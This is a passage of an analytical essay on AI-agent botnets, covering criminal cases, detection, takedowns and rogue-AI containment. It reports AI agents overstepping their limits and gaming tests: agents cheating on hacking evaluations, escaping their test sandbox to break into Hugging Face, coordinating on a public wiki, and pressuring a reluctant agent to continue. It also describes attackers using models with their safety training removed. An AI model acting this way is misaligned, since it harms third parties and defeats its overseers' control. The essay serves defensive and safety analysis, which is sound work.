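He also couldn't get strong models to do the attacking. Commercial models helped him build his infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-weight models also refused and lectured him on cyber law. He fell back on local models with their safety training removed. Acronis found these less effective and short of computing power, and the volume of their output and its many mistakes complicated his work. He had told the agents not to bother him with questions, and they skipped potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they judged them out of scope.

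A stronger orchestrator might have corrected some of these mistakes, but BOSSAI also shows why an attacker may not have one. The models best able to plan an attack refused, and the attacker had to supervise the weak ones himself.

The agents appear to have run on the attacker's own hardware rather than on his victims' machines. Their conversations and tools were on his server, he ran the models locally, and Reyes's list of what happened at each target doesn't include an agent installed there. He was also short of computing power, which suggests he had no supply of captured GPUs. BOSSAI is therefore good evidence that one person can use weak agents against many organisations, but it isn't an example of a botnet.

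An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 is better evidence of an AI orchestrator. Over four days, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took control of 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records, according to the Israeli AI company Dream, cited in CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Lagonsin's *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. According to Furze's *Rogue AI*, up to eight agents worked at once, and the attackers built the system from two free open-source agent programs.

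According to Dream, the system coordinated much of the intrusion and worked out which path to try next. That is closer to planning than following a fixed sequence of tasks, as the 2025 espionage campaign may have done. It isn't clear whether the planning model was stronger than the models that carried out its plans.

It is also unclear how much of the work people did. SecureWorld titled its article *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents but described a "hybrid approach" that combined the agents with conventional operations, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*. The security company Tenable used the term "near-autonomous" in *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

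These descriptions may be compatible, since people could have chosen the target, prepared the attack and then left the agents to work for four days. But "fully autonomous" suggests more than the ministry confirmed, and the ministry had access to the attacked systems.

Taiwan's monitoring staff noticed the activity that same month, and alerts went out from 20 July. The affected agencies have since dealt with the intrusion. The attackers took over accounts and gained access to data through them, but there is no sign that they ran their models on the government's computers.

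### An AI at the controls of an ordinary botnet

The eight-machine botnet at a dental clinic is the best-documented case of an AI running a botnet for someone. Trend Micro, which publishes this research under the name TrendAI, obtained 200 logs of conversations between a Russian speaker known as "bandcampro" and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* covers 19 March to 21 April 2026. The attacker made requests as simple as asking which machines were online or what files were on the doctor's computer.

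The infected computers ran a short program that checked a server for commands every few seconds and carried them out, while all of the reasoning happened in Google's model. TrendAI estimates that an experienced developer could write the program in a day.

The report's title refers to the day the attacker moved the botnet to a new server. Security software had begun to block the infected machines' connections to the old server, so he told the agent to do it. Six minutes later the new server was running, but no machines were connected to it. There were still none when he came back from a break an hour and a half later. The agent eventually worked out that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic and told him to shut it down. All the machines were back two hours and 40 minutes after he had started.

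That is still fast, especially as he did none of the debugging. It is also one of the few real examples of an AI helping a botnet recover from defenders' actions. But the blocking was automatic, with no sign of a person trying to outwit him, and the attacker, rather than the AI, decided to move.

TrendAI also states that he did only 11% of the work, but this figure is his share of the text in the logs. That is a poor measure of work when one party gives short orders and the other writes code. The report also states that the AI wrote twelve times as many words as he did, but a split of 89% to 11% would mean about eight times as many.

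Two failures in the logs matter for the botnet argument. In one session, the attacker asked for a program that would spread through a network by itself and infect as many machines as possible. The agent refused, although he had already persuaded it to help with the rest of the operation. TrendAI found that when he couldn't get around a refusal, he gave up and moved on to something else. In another session, the agent was using stolen passwords to get into a company and had found an internal administration page, but the conversation grew too long and the model lost track of its task. Small models often lose context like this, but this was a large commercial model.

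In ToxNetV2, a botnet of Linux machines, the AI is part of the malware. According to *ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026 by the malware-analysis company Joe Security, the botnet's controller regularly collects information about the infected machines and sends it to GLM-5.2, which runs on an Nvidia service. The controller turns some of the model's recommendations into a queue of proposed actions. A few minor actions can run automatically, but a person has to approve the rest.

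The human check may be weaker than it sounds, because a single command approves everything in the queue. Even so, the AI is closer to an adviser than an orchestrator, and it runs only on the controller's side. The ordinary bots can scan for new victims, spread and flood targets with traffic, but they use conventional code to do it.

ToxNetV2 uses GLM-5.2 only to review the state of the botnet and suggest what to do next. Its developer might have been able to give the model a larger role, since GLM-5.2 could replicate across cheap devices in Anthropic's simplified tests. Joe Security's analysis of the program is good evidence of what the malware can do, but not of how many machines it controls or whether the model's advice is any good.

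### Agents on victims' machines

In September 2026, researchers described two pieces of malware that put some of the decision-making on the infected machine, although the models that make the decisions run elsewhere.

The first is CLOSEDQUORUM, an implant (malware that stays on a computer and acts for the attacker) built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows machines. It asks up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, what to do next and takes the action that gets the most votes. Ordinary implants wait for instructions from a person or from the attacker's server. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), published by Cisco's security research group Talos, explains that the design works by reducing the decision to a limited set of choices.

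Voting is a simple way to catch errors without an orchestrator. If three models each choose well 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will choose well in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of cases. The gain is smaller if the models tend to make the same mistakes, and it disappears if they always do.

Nobody has shown that the design works in practice. The version that Talos found in public circulation had placeholders instead of keys for the AI services, so the researchers never saw a complete run. Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used it against a victim, though it linked the developer to posts on criminal forums. The design has no command server for the police to seize, but it depends on AI companies, each of which can cancel a key. Each implant queries the models only about its own machine, so nothing coordinates the infected machines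 as a group.

The second, Carbonato, comes closest to a botnet of AI agents. In August, the security company ThreatDown found an archive of the operation's software that had been open to anyone since May. The files dated from October 2024 to August 2026, according to ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026). The botnet breaks into servers that run Docker, a common system for packaging and running software, when their owners have left them open to the internet without a password. It then searches neighbouring networks for more such servers.

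On each captured server, the botnet installs an ordinary open-source agent with new instructions to keep its access to the machine, collect login details and carry out any task its operators send through Telegram. The agent passes each task to a model through an outside gateway, runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results, as The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) explains.

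Each captured machine therefore has an agent that can work out how to do a task under local conditions, as the first premise of the botnet argument requires of a sub-agent. But people orchestrate these agents. The victims' machines run the agent's loop, which takes very little computing power, while the model runs elsewhere. The botnet uses a conventional script to spread and a conventional feature to restart the malware when someone deletes it. The leaked archive is good evidence of how the operators built Carbonato, but poor evidence of how many machines they have captured or how well the agents perform.

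The operators told the agents to prioritize keys to AI services. They may want to sell the keys, since criminals already trade in them. They could also use them to pay for the agents' reasoning, in which case the victims would be supplying the computing power through their accounts rather than their hardware.

In July 2026 Flare, a company that monitors underground forums, reported that a criminal was advertising a botnet much closer to the full scenario. The botnet, called Mycelium, supposedly sorts infected machines by what they offer, such as a GPU, a local model or stolen access to a commercial model. A central system would then give each machine suitable work, reserving the best commercial models for valuable targets and using local models for bulk jobs. *Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026) notes that the seller provided no code or proof, and further searches found no other trace of the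 botnet.

Morag still considers the claims technically credible, because nearly every individual capability has appeared in earlier malware. This is a weak reason to believe the claims as a whole, since most of those capabilities, such as breaking in, hiding and stealing passwords, are common to botnets. The system that would share out AI work among unreliable stolen machines has the least precedent. The advertisement does show that someone thought criminals might pay for such a product.

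The table leaves out Mycelium, since nobody has shown that it exists.

| Case | Sub-agents that can reason | AI orchestrator | Stolen hardware that runs models | Survival against active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | Yes | No, a person | No sign of it | No evidence |
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Yes | Yes, but perhaps no stronger than the other agents | No sign of it | Agencies dealt with the intrusion |
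| Dental clinic botnet | No | Yes, on a person's orders | No | Recovered once from automatic blocking |
| ToxNetV2 | No | Mostly an adviser | No | No evidence |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | In the design, using outside models | No | No | No evidence |
| Carbonato | Yes, using outside models | No, people | No, only the agents' software | Conventional restarting only |

The hardware column is the emptiest. Attackers have tried to use AI servers that strangers left open, but none of these six cases includes evidence that a model ran on a machine the attacker had captured. In this respect, laboratory experiments have gone well beyond what attackers are known to have done. Attackers probably have little need to find GPUs on other people's networks when they can use a commercial service, a stolen key or a computer at home.

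### How far to trust the reports

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in making the attacks sound new and dangerous. This bias shows mostly in titles and summaries. Talos calls CLOSEDQUORUM the first reported autonomous implant of its kind, although it never saw the program complete a run. Flare's title calls Mycelium the "First Ever Witnessed" botnet of its type, but Flare had seen only an advertisement. The article also invites readers to try Flare's monitoring service. Joe Security's report on ToxNetV2 also demonstrates the company's own analysis product.

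The details in the reports are more reliable than the headlines. Talos stated clearly what it had not seen. Acronis spent much of its summary on the agents' refusals and mistakes, and argued that people underreport how often AI agents fail. A company that only wanted to frighten customers would have left these details out. The logs, code and server contents are also harder to exaggerate than a judgement about how autonomous an attack was.

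A bigger problem is that public knowledge of AI-run attacks comes disproportionately from careless attackers, and more careful ones may have got further. Researchers found BOSSAI, Carbonato and an operation by Silent Lynx, a spying group with suspected links to Kazakhstan, through systems that the attackers had left exposed. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an open server with more than a dozen gigabytes of stolen documents, hacking tools and records of Silent Lynx's AI agent.

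A large botnet of AI agents would still be hard to hide, because it would leave its software on every machine it captured, and any one of thousands of owners might find a copy. A small one, on a few dozen well-chosen servers, would be much easier to miss. So the lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence that no large botnet of this kind exists, but weak evidence that no small one does.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

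AI let these attackers do more with less skill and fewer people. TrendAI argues that running a botnet like the dental clinic one used to take years of specialised experience, whereas the attacker's agent could work from instructions that fill four printed pages. BOSSAI's operator aimed his agents at hundreds of organisations without human help, though few of the attacks succeeded.

The methods, however, were mostly familiar. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, published in November 2026, Dekel and Fakterman of the security company Palo Alto Networks described campaigns in which agents broke into several kinds of system. They found that the agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. BOSSAI succeeded by exploiting default passwords, systems left open and a well-known type of web application flaw.

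Some recent attacks were very fast. An intruder using an AI tool planted backdoors on three servers at an internet provider within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports another attack, in which a criminal used a team of agents to obtain thousands of login details in less than six hours. Ordinary scripts can also be fast, so these times alone don't show how much the AI contributed.

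The lack of novelty does little to weaken the botnet argument, which only requires agents to carry out familiar attacks in large numbers and to keep going. Persistence matters more, and the cases from 2026 contain plenty of evidence of agents that keep trying to get into a system but almost none of agents that stay in while someone is trying to remove them.

In most of these operations, people also acted as the orchestrator. The operators of Carbonato and Silent Lynx sent their agents instructions over Telegram, and ToxNetV2's developer added an approval step. They may have done this by choice as much as because of the technology's limits, since a criminal who wants money or a spy who wants particular documents has good reason to stay in control. BOSSAI's operator gave his agents more freedom and lost targets as a result.

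Other attackers have been more willing to let agents act on their own. In July 2026, according to The Hacker News, one hacker based in China used an agent that chose targets, found tools and launched attacks without human intervention. A separate group left an agent to attack Thailand's finance ministry unattended, and it got into several systems there.

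## Could defenders detect it and shut it down?

Police have dismantled many ordinary botnets, usually by attacking several parts of the operation at once. One of the largest was Qakbot, which criminals used to get ransomware into companies. In August 2023, authorities took action against it in seven countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The FBI got into the botnet's servers and identified more than 700,000 infected computers, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption*. The FBI then redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which removed the malware from victims' machines. The agencies also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency and, according to The Star's *US says it and partners have taken down notorious 'Qakbot' hacking network* (2023), 52 servers.

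### A takedown that didn't last

In March 2026, US authorities seized internet domains and virtual servers that controlled four botnets, including one called Kimwolf. The four had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and routers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Canadian and German police acted against the suspected operators at the same time.

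Two months later, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old from Ottawa whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. Investigators say they connected him to it through internet addresses, online accounts, payment records and messages, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). But CyberScoop's *Alleged leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada* cites court records indicating that Kimwolf was running again by then. It also quotes Zach Edwards of the security company Infoblox, who expects a game of "Whac-A-Mole" with botnet operators for as long as hundreds of millions of insecure devices remain online.

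Fixing the flaw that let Kimwolf spread may have done as much to curb the botnet as seizing its servers. Synthient, a small security company, helped fix this widespread flaw, and KrebsOnSecurity credits the researchers involved with slowing the botnet dramatically.

### Which steps still work against agents

Seizing servers still disrupts a botnet of AI agents if an orchestrator or a person uses those servers to hand out tasks. But an AI can speed up the botnet's recovery, as one did for the dental clinic botnet. Seizing a server would do little against a worm like the Toronto one, which Guan and colleagues designed to have no single point of control.

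Redirecting traffic works because ordinary bots obey whoever controls the channel, and some AI agents might too. Carbonato's agents carry out the tasks they receive through Telegram, so they would presumably remove themselves if the order came from the operators' account. But an agent that compares new orders with its original goal might refuse.

Wiping an infected computer removes an agent just as it removes other malware. Cleaning hundreds of thousands of machines remotely would be harder. The FBI was able to do this with Qakbot because all the machines had the same program on them. Agents that adapt to each machine may install themselves differently and leave different changes behind, so investigators might have to examine many machines individually.

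Police can at least help owners find out that their machines have been infected. In November 2026, US authorities removed Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, while the Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers to find and notify victims (US Department of Justice, *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, 2026). The wider operation involved Europol and nine countries, and it exposed 6.4 million stolen login details (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026). Once the owners change their passwords, no agent can use the stolen ones.

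Arrests remain useful as long as people are in charge, as they were in most cases reported so far. Arrests might not stop an operation that its owners left to run by itself, and they would not help against one that an AI started without being told to.

### What defenders could notice

An agent explores, makes mistakes and queries a model, all of which leaves traces. Guan and colleagues report that the Toronto worm produced regular traffic, reused passwords and left new login keys on machines. The table lists other signs defenders could look for.

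| Sign | Why an agent would produce it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the network | It has to find targets | Routine security checks |
| Repeated failed attempts | More than half of the Toronto worm's break-in attempts failed | Forgotten passwords, faulty software |
| Heavy use of a GPU | The model has to run somewhere | The owner's own AI work |
| A very large download | A 27-billion-parameter model takes up at least 13.5 gigabytes | Staff installing a model |
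| Long exchanges of text with a GPU machine | Each target takes hundreds of queries | The company's own AI assistant |

Each sign has an innocent explanation, so defenders learn most from activity that is unusual for that machine. Heavy GPU use is normal on a research department's server but suspicious on one that usually sits idle. Companies that keep a list of their GPU machines and know what normally runs on them would spot unusual activity much more easily.

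Defenders may also have more time than they would with an older worm. The Toronto worm took five days to reach half the network, which would be long enough for a person to read an alert and act on it. However, a worm designed to hide might not trigger an alert that soon.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) studied detection in more detail and expect three difficulties. First, malicious agents may vary their code and behaviour so much that defenders can't build a recognisable profile of an attack. In 2025, Google documented malware that prompted the company's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's source code every hour. Malicious agents may also blend in with the AI agents that companies use to administer their own computers. Second, an attack may use models from several companies, so no single company sees enough to recognise it. Third, many sophisticated attacks at once could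 overwhelm security staff, who now rely on being able to set simple attacks aside.

The first difficulty is so far mostly a prediction, since the agents in the campaigns Palo Alto Networks described were still easy to recognise by their traces. The second has already happened, for example in an attack on Mexico's government that used both Claude and an OpenAI model.

### Delay, defend, detect, disrupt

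Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide the defence into four layers: delay (slowing the spread of the most dangerous AI tools), defend (making targets harder to break into), detect (identifying hostile agents' activity) and disrupt (attacking the agents' infrastructure and making their operations costly). They want governments and companies to prioritise detection, partly because defenders have to find an operation before they can disrupt it.

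They also argue that small improvements in detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chances, and cite Lohn's work in support. In Lohn's example of 100,000 attackers and 15 defences that each take 20 attempts to break, let d be the chance that defenders notice any one attempt. The probability that at least one attacker gets through unnoticed is

R = 1 − (1 − (1 − d)³⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰

If defenders notice 3% of attempts, a breach is almost certain. If they notice 4%, the risk falls to about 38%, and if they notice 5%, it falls to 2%.

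This calculation understates the risk because it assumes that every defence takes exactly 20 attempts. If 20 is only the average, some attackers will finish early, and the risk at 5% detection rises to about 87%. Defenders would then have to notice about 8% of attempts to bring the risk down to 3%. A few percentage points of detection still separate likely failure from likely success, but nobody knows what share of an agent's attempts a typical company would notice.

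To improve detection, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that AI agents dealing with critical infrastructure carry identifiers that others can verify. Hostile agents have no reason to carry genuine ones, so the main benefit would be making unidentified agents stand out. They also recommend decoy systems, or honeypots, to attract agents, and an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share what they have seen. Decoys have the best record of these proposals, since the honeypots of 2026 caught several operators trying to run offensive agents on other people's AI servers. The exchange would help detect attacks that use several companies' models, but only for companies that take part.

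### Where defenders can cut it off

If an orchestrator uses a commercial AI service, the company that runs the service can refuse its requests or close its account. Refusals held back the operator of BOSSAI, and Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. No company can do this if the orchestrator is a local model. Guan and colleagues warn that a future worm could also steal keys to commercial services, which would give it better models but make it partly dependent on the companies that provide them.

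A botnet that runs local models has a different weak point, its GPUs. If only one machine in 500 has a GPU, a botnet of 1,000 machines relies on about two of them to run its models. The scarcer GPUs are, the more agents defenders can stop by finding and shutting down one machine that has one, although they would still need to remove the malware from the other machines.

Breaking the paths of spread works wherever the model runs. Suppose that each infected machine infects r others per day and stays infected for an average of T days. The number of machines it infects before someone cleans it is then

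R = r × T

The outbreak grows if R, the average number of new machines each agent captures, is above 1, and dies out if R stays below 1. An agent that captures a new machine every two days and lasts ten days has an R of 5. If defenders find it after one day on average, R is 0.5. They could also bring R below 1 without faster detection by making each capture take more than ten days.

Guan and colleagues recommend several measures that would reduce r. Dividing a network into small segments limits how many machines an agent can reach from any one of them. Under a "zero trust" design, machines and users must prove their right to access something each time they request it, so an agent gains less from being inside the network. Installing fewer programs on each machine and patching them leaves an agent fewer flaws to find. Resetting stolen passwords makes them useless to every agent that has learned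 them.

Defenders have to assess different kinds of machine together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a malicious instruction spreads among two classes of AI agents. Neither class could sustain the outbreak alone, but because each also infects the other, every generation of infections is about 9% larger than the last (R = 1.092). Isolating the agents and preventing the instruction from persisting in them reduces R to 0.381, so the outbreak dies out. Similarly, a company could protect its servers well enough to stop a worm there, but the worm could keep returning from the company's cameras and printers.

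Many organisations have put off these familiar measures for years. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls ordinary safeguards such as firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, which is another reason to keep T short.

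### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same abilities to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Guan and colleagues suggest using AI to test a company's network for ways in and to help with fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Defenders have some advantages, such as access to the source code, permission to test at any hour and no need to hide.

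There is already some evidence that AI helps to find flaws. In 2025, companies that pay outsiders to find flaws in their software were flooded with AI-generated reports of flaws that didn't exist. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that this problem appeared to have gone by 2026. They cite the developers of curl, a program for transferring data, who were receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI tools existed. They also praise Project Glasswing, which restricts access to models with dangerous hacking abilities and uses AI to look for flaws in important digital infrastructure.

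Finding a flaw doesn't protect a device until someone installs the patch, as WannaCry showed. Companies often delay because a patch might break something else, so Guan and colleagues want tools that automatically check whether patches work. AI could speed up that checking, but it can't make the owner of an old webcam install an update, or make a manufacturer write one. If AI helps defenders find many more flaws, the best-run companies will probably become much safer, while attackers will have more published flaws to try on everyone else.

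### Would scattered cells survive?

In 2024, before anyone had demonstrated a worm like the Toronto one, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether the world could shut down AI agents that had escaped human control. Some imagined agents of roughly human ability working in dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Each cell would find its own computers and protect itself in its own way, so discovering one would reveal little about the others. Insurgencies and criminal hacking groups have often survived determined attempts to destroy them, and METR expected the authorities to struggle to find hidden clusters of GPUs. These researchers thought the world could keep rogue agents away from most GPUs but might not be able to eliminate them.

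Others replied that the more agents there are and the more they do, the easier they are to notice. They thought governments would find it hard to stop the agents from committing crimes, but fairly easy to stop them from paying for computing. They also argued that if countries could agree to slow AI development, they could agree to restrict rogue agents. The first side answered that companies are easier to restrain than rogue agents because they have human employees whom a government can track, while a group of agents might have none.

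Part of this dispute is about elimination and part is about containment. Suppose there are 100 cells, and the authorities have a 90% chance of finding each one within a year. The chance that they find all of them is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 38,000. On average, ten cells would survive. But to get back to 100, each survivor would have to start nine new cells without attracting attention. So the authorities could almost certainly not eliminate the agents in a year, yet could reduce their numbers greatly and perhaps keep them low.

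Evidence from 2026 supports the first side on survival. Kimwolf returned within about two months of losing its servers. Gootloader began infecting computers in 2018, and the authorities didn't disrupt it until 2026. Both were ordinary botnets run by people, so a botnet evidently doesn't need AI to last for years.

There is also some evidence that defenders can contain these operations. Fixing one weakness slowed Kimwolf, and Taiwan's monitoring staff noticed the AI attack on its government in the month it happened. But noisy operations are the easiest to find, so reported cases are weak evidence of how well quieter ones do.

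Small models have since strengthened both arguments. In 2024, some of the researchers assumed a model of about five terabytes, which would have needed around ten servers with eight GPUs each. The Toronto worm's model runs on one GPU. A cell can therefore be much smaller and easier to hide than they expected, but it is also much less capable, so its survival matters less. A few surviving cells would be most dangerous if they later upgraded to a better model, which they could download once it became available.

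### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three measures for use if ordinary containment fails completely and an AI that has spread around the world threatens a catastrophe. The United States might be able to take these measures alone and at short notice.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. At its strongest, such a pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. Each one would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. The explosions could also cripple power grids that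 people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war. An AI with good backups might recover sooner than its opponents.

The second is to shut down the internet, which has few central points of failure. One method is to stop the largest network operators from directing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Another is to disable the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, as stored copies of the records expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A third is to physically disconnect the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables. This would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would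 keep working.

A shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety and many other services. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal from infected machines without using the internet.

The third measure is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find the rogue AI and delete it. Either might get out of control. Strict limits on a hunter would make it safer but perhaps too weak to defeat the rogue AI. A hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to scavenge. That advantage would be especially large against a botnet that depends on a few stolen GPUs.

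Vermeer considers specialised AI more promising than an electromagnetic pulse or a global internet shutdown, though highly speculative, and concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. A botnet of weaker agents would hardly justify the pulse or the shutdown, since either could do far more harm than the botnet. More local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data centre, would be a better response. Vermeer leaves these out because they lack global reach, but argues that countries that plan together could respond locally and quickly.

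Defenders would also have to agree on when to act. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when an AI's escape from human control should trigger an emergency response. Officials could therefore spend the first days of an outbreak, when there are the fewest machines to clean, deciding whether it was an emergency.

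## Would an AI do this without being told to?

In the Toronto and Palisade experiments, agents broke into machines and copied themselves because researchers had told them to. Such experiments measure capability, which is what an agent can do when asked, but not propensity, which is how often it does something harmful that nobody asked for. An AI that started a botnet by itself would need both the capability and the propensity to do so.

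Cheating on tests is a mild example of AI models misbehaving without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to complete its task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported in July 2026 that every model the institute tested on hacking exercises tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. On the day the institute announced these results, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.

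The break-in used at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Earlier benchmarks had suggested that frontier models could do this when their safeguards were off, but hadn't shown that a model would choose to.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure everything the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

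On 8 July, an agent that couldn't solve its task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Over the next few days, hundreds of agents used the same place as a message board. They shared what they found, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. By then, agents also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

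Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Published figures for the size of the incident vary because they are counts of different things.

| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
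|---|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI launched on the test | Tens of thousands | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Messages and files on the board | Over 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Attackers' actions in Hugging Face's records | Over 17,000 | Hugging Face |

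The agents were trying to get a good score. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within four hours, the agents could produce the right flag for any task, according to a summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026). But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check, so they could have handed in their flags and stopped, and breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

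The test conditions had a large effect on the agents' behavior. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

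### An orchestrator nobody appointed

OpenAI hadn't put any agent in charge, but one took on much of the coordination. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators replaced part of the name), and it took over from the agent that had started the board, with the same task but a larger budget. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that came originally from PHASEONE[big].

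This is the best evidence so far that an orchestrated group can form without anyone planning it, but it is weaker evidence for a strong agent directing weak ones. One internal OpenAI model did most of the work, so the orchestrator was probably no more capable than the agents it directed. The agents also obstructed one another, and some ignored requests to pause.

Some of the agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and left, and a few took action to stop the transfer of private data. Others were reluctant at first but gave in under pressure. One agent paused because it recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated that as authorisation and continued. An orchestrator in a botnet might overcome a sub-agent's reluctance just as easily.

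OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. But companies run very large numbers of agents. Suppose each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of starting something like this. The chance that at least one of 30,000 agents does so is about 95%. If each agent's chance is a hundred times lower, the chance that at least one does so falls to about 3% for 30,000 agents, but is still about 95% for three million. One agent may be enough if others find its messages and join it.

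The evidence about the breach is unusually rich, but OpenAI controlled much of it. The investigators spent six days at its offices and studied events only up to 13 July, so they didn't cover the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They write that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

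### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had already used a public website in a similar way. On 24 May they began posting on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers that anyone can edit. They made most of their edits, about 13,000, in the week after 16 June, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. They shared test answers and ways around their own restrictions.

The researchers who discovered this found more than 15,000 edits, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents chose those names themselves, and one agent could have used several, so 3,700 isn't a reliable count of agents.

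When a moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backup copies. But activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, and the researchers drew a similar conclusion from visits to the site by addresses linked to the company. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and called the behaviour misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions.

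Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who reviewed some of the messages, told Reuters that the greatest threat may be "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI" rather than a single superintelligent system. The botnet argument has a similar conclusion. However, these agents came from one of the leading AI companies, so their behavior is poor evidence of what weak models would do. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where agents gathered.

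### Four incidents at Anthropic

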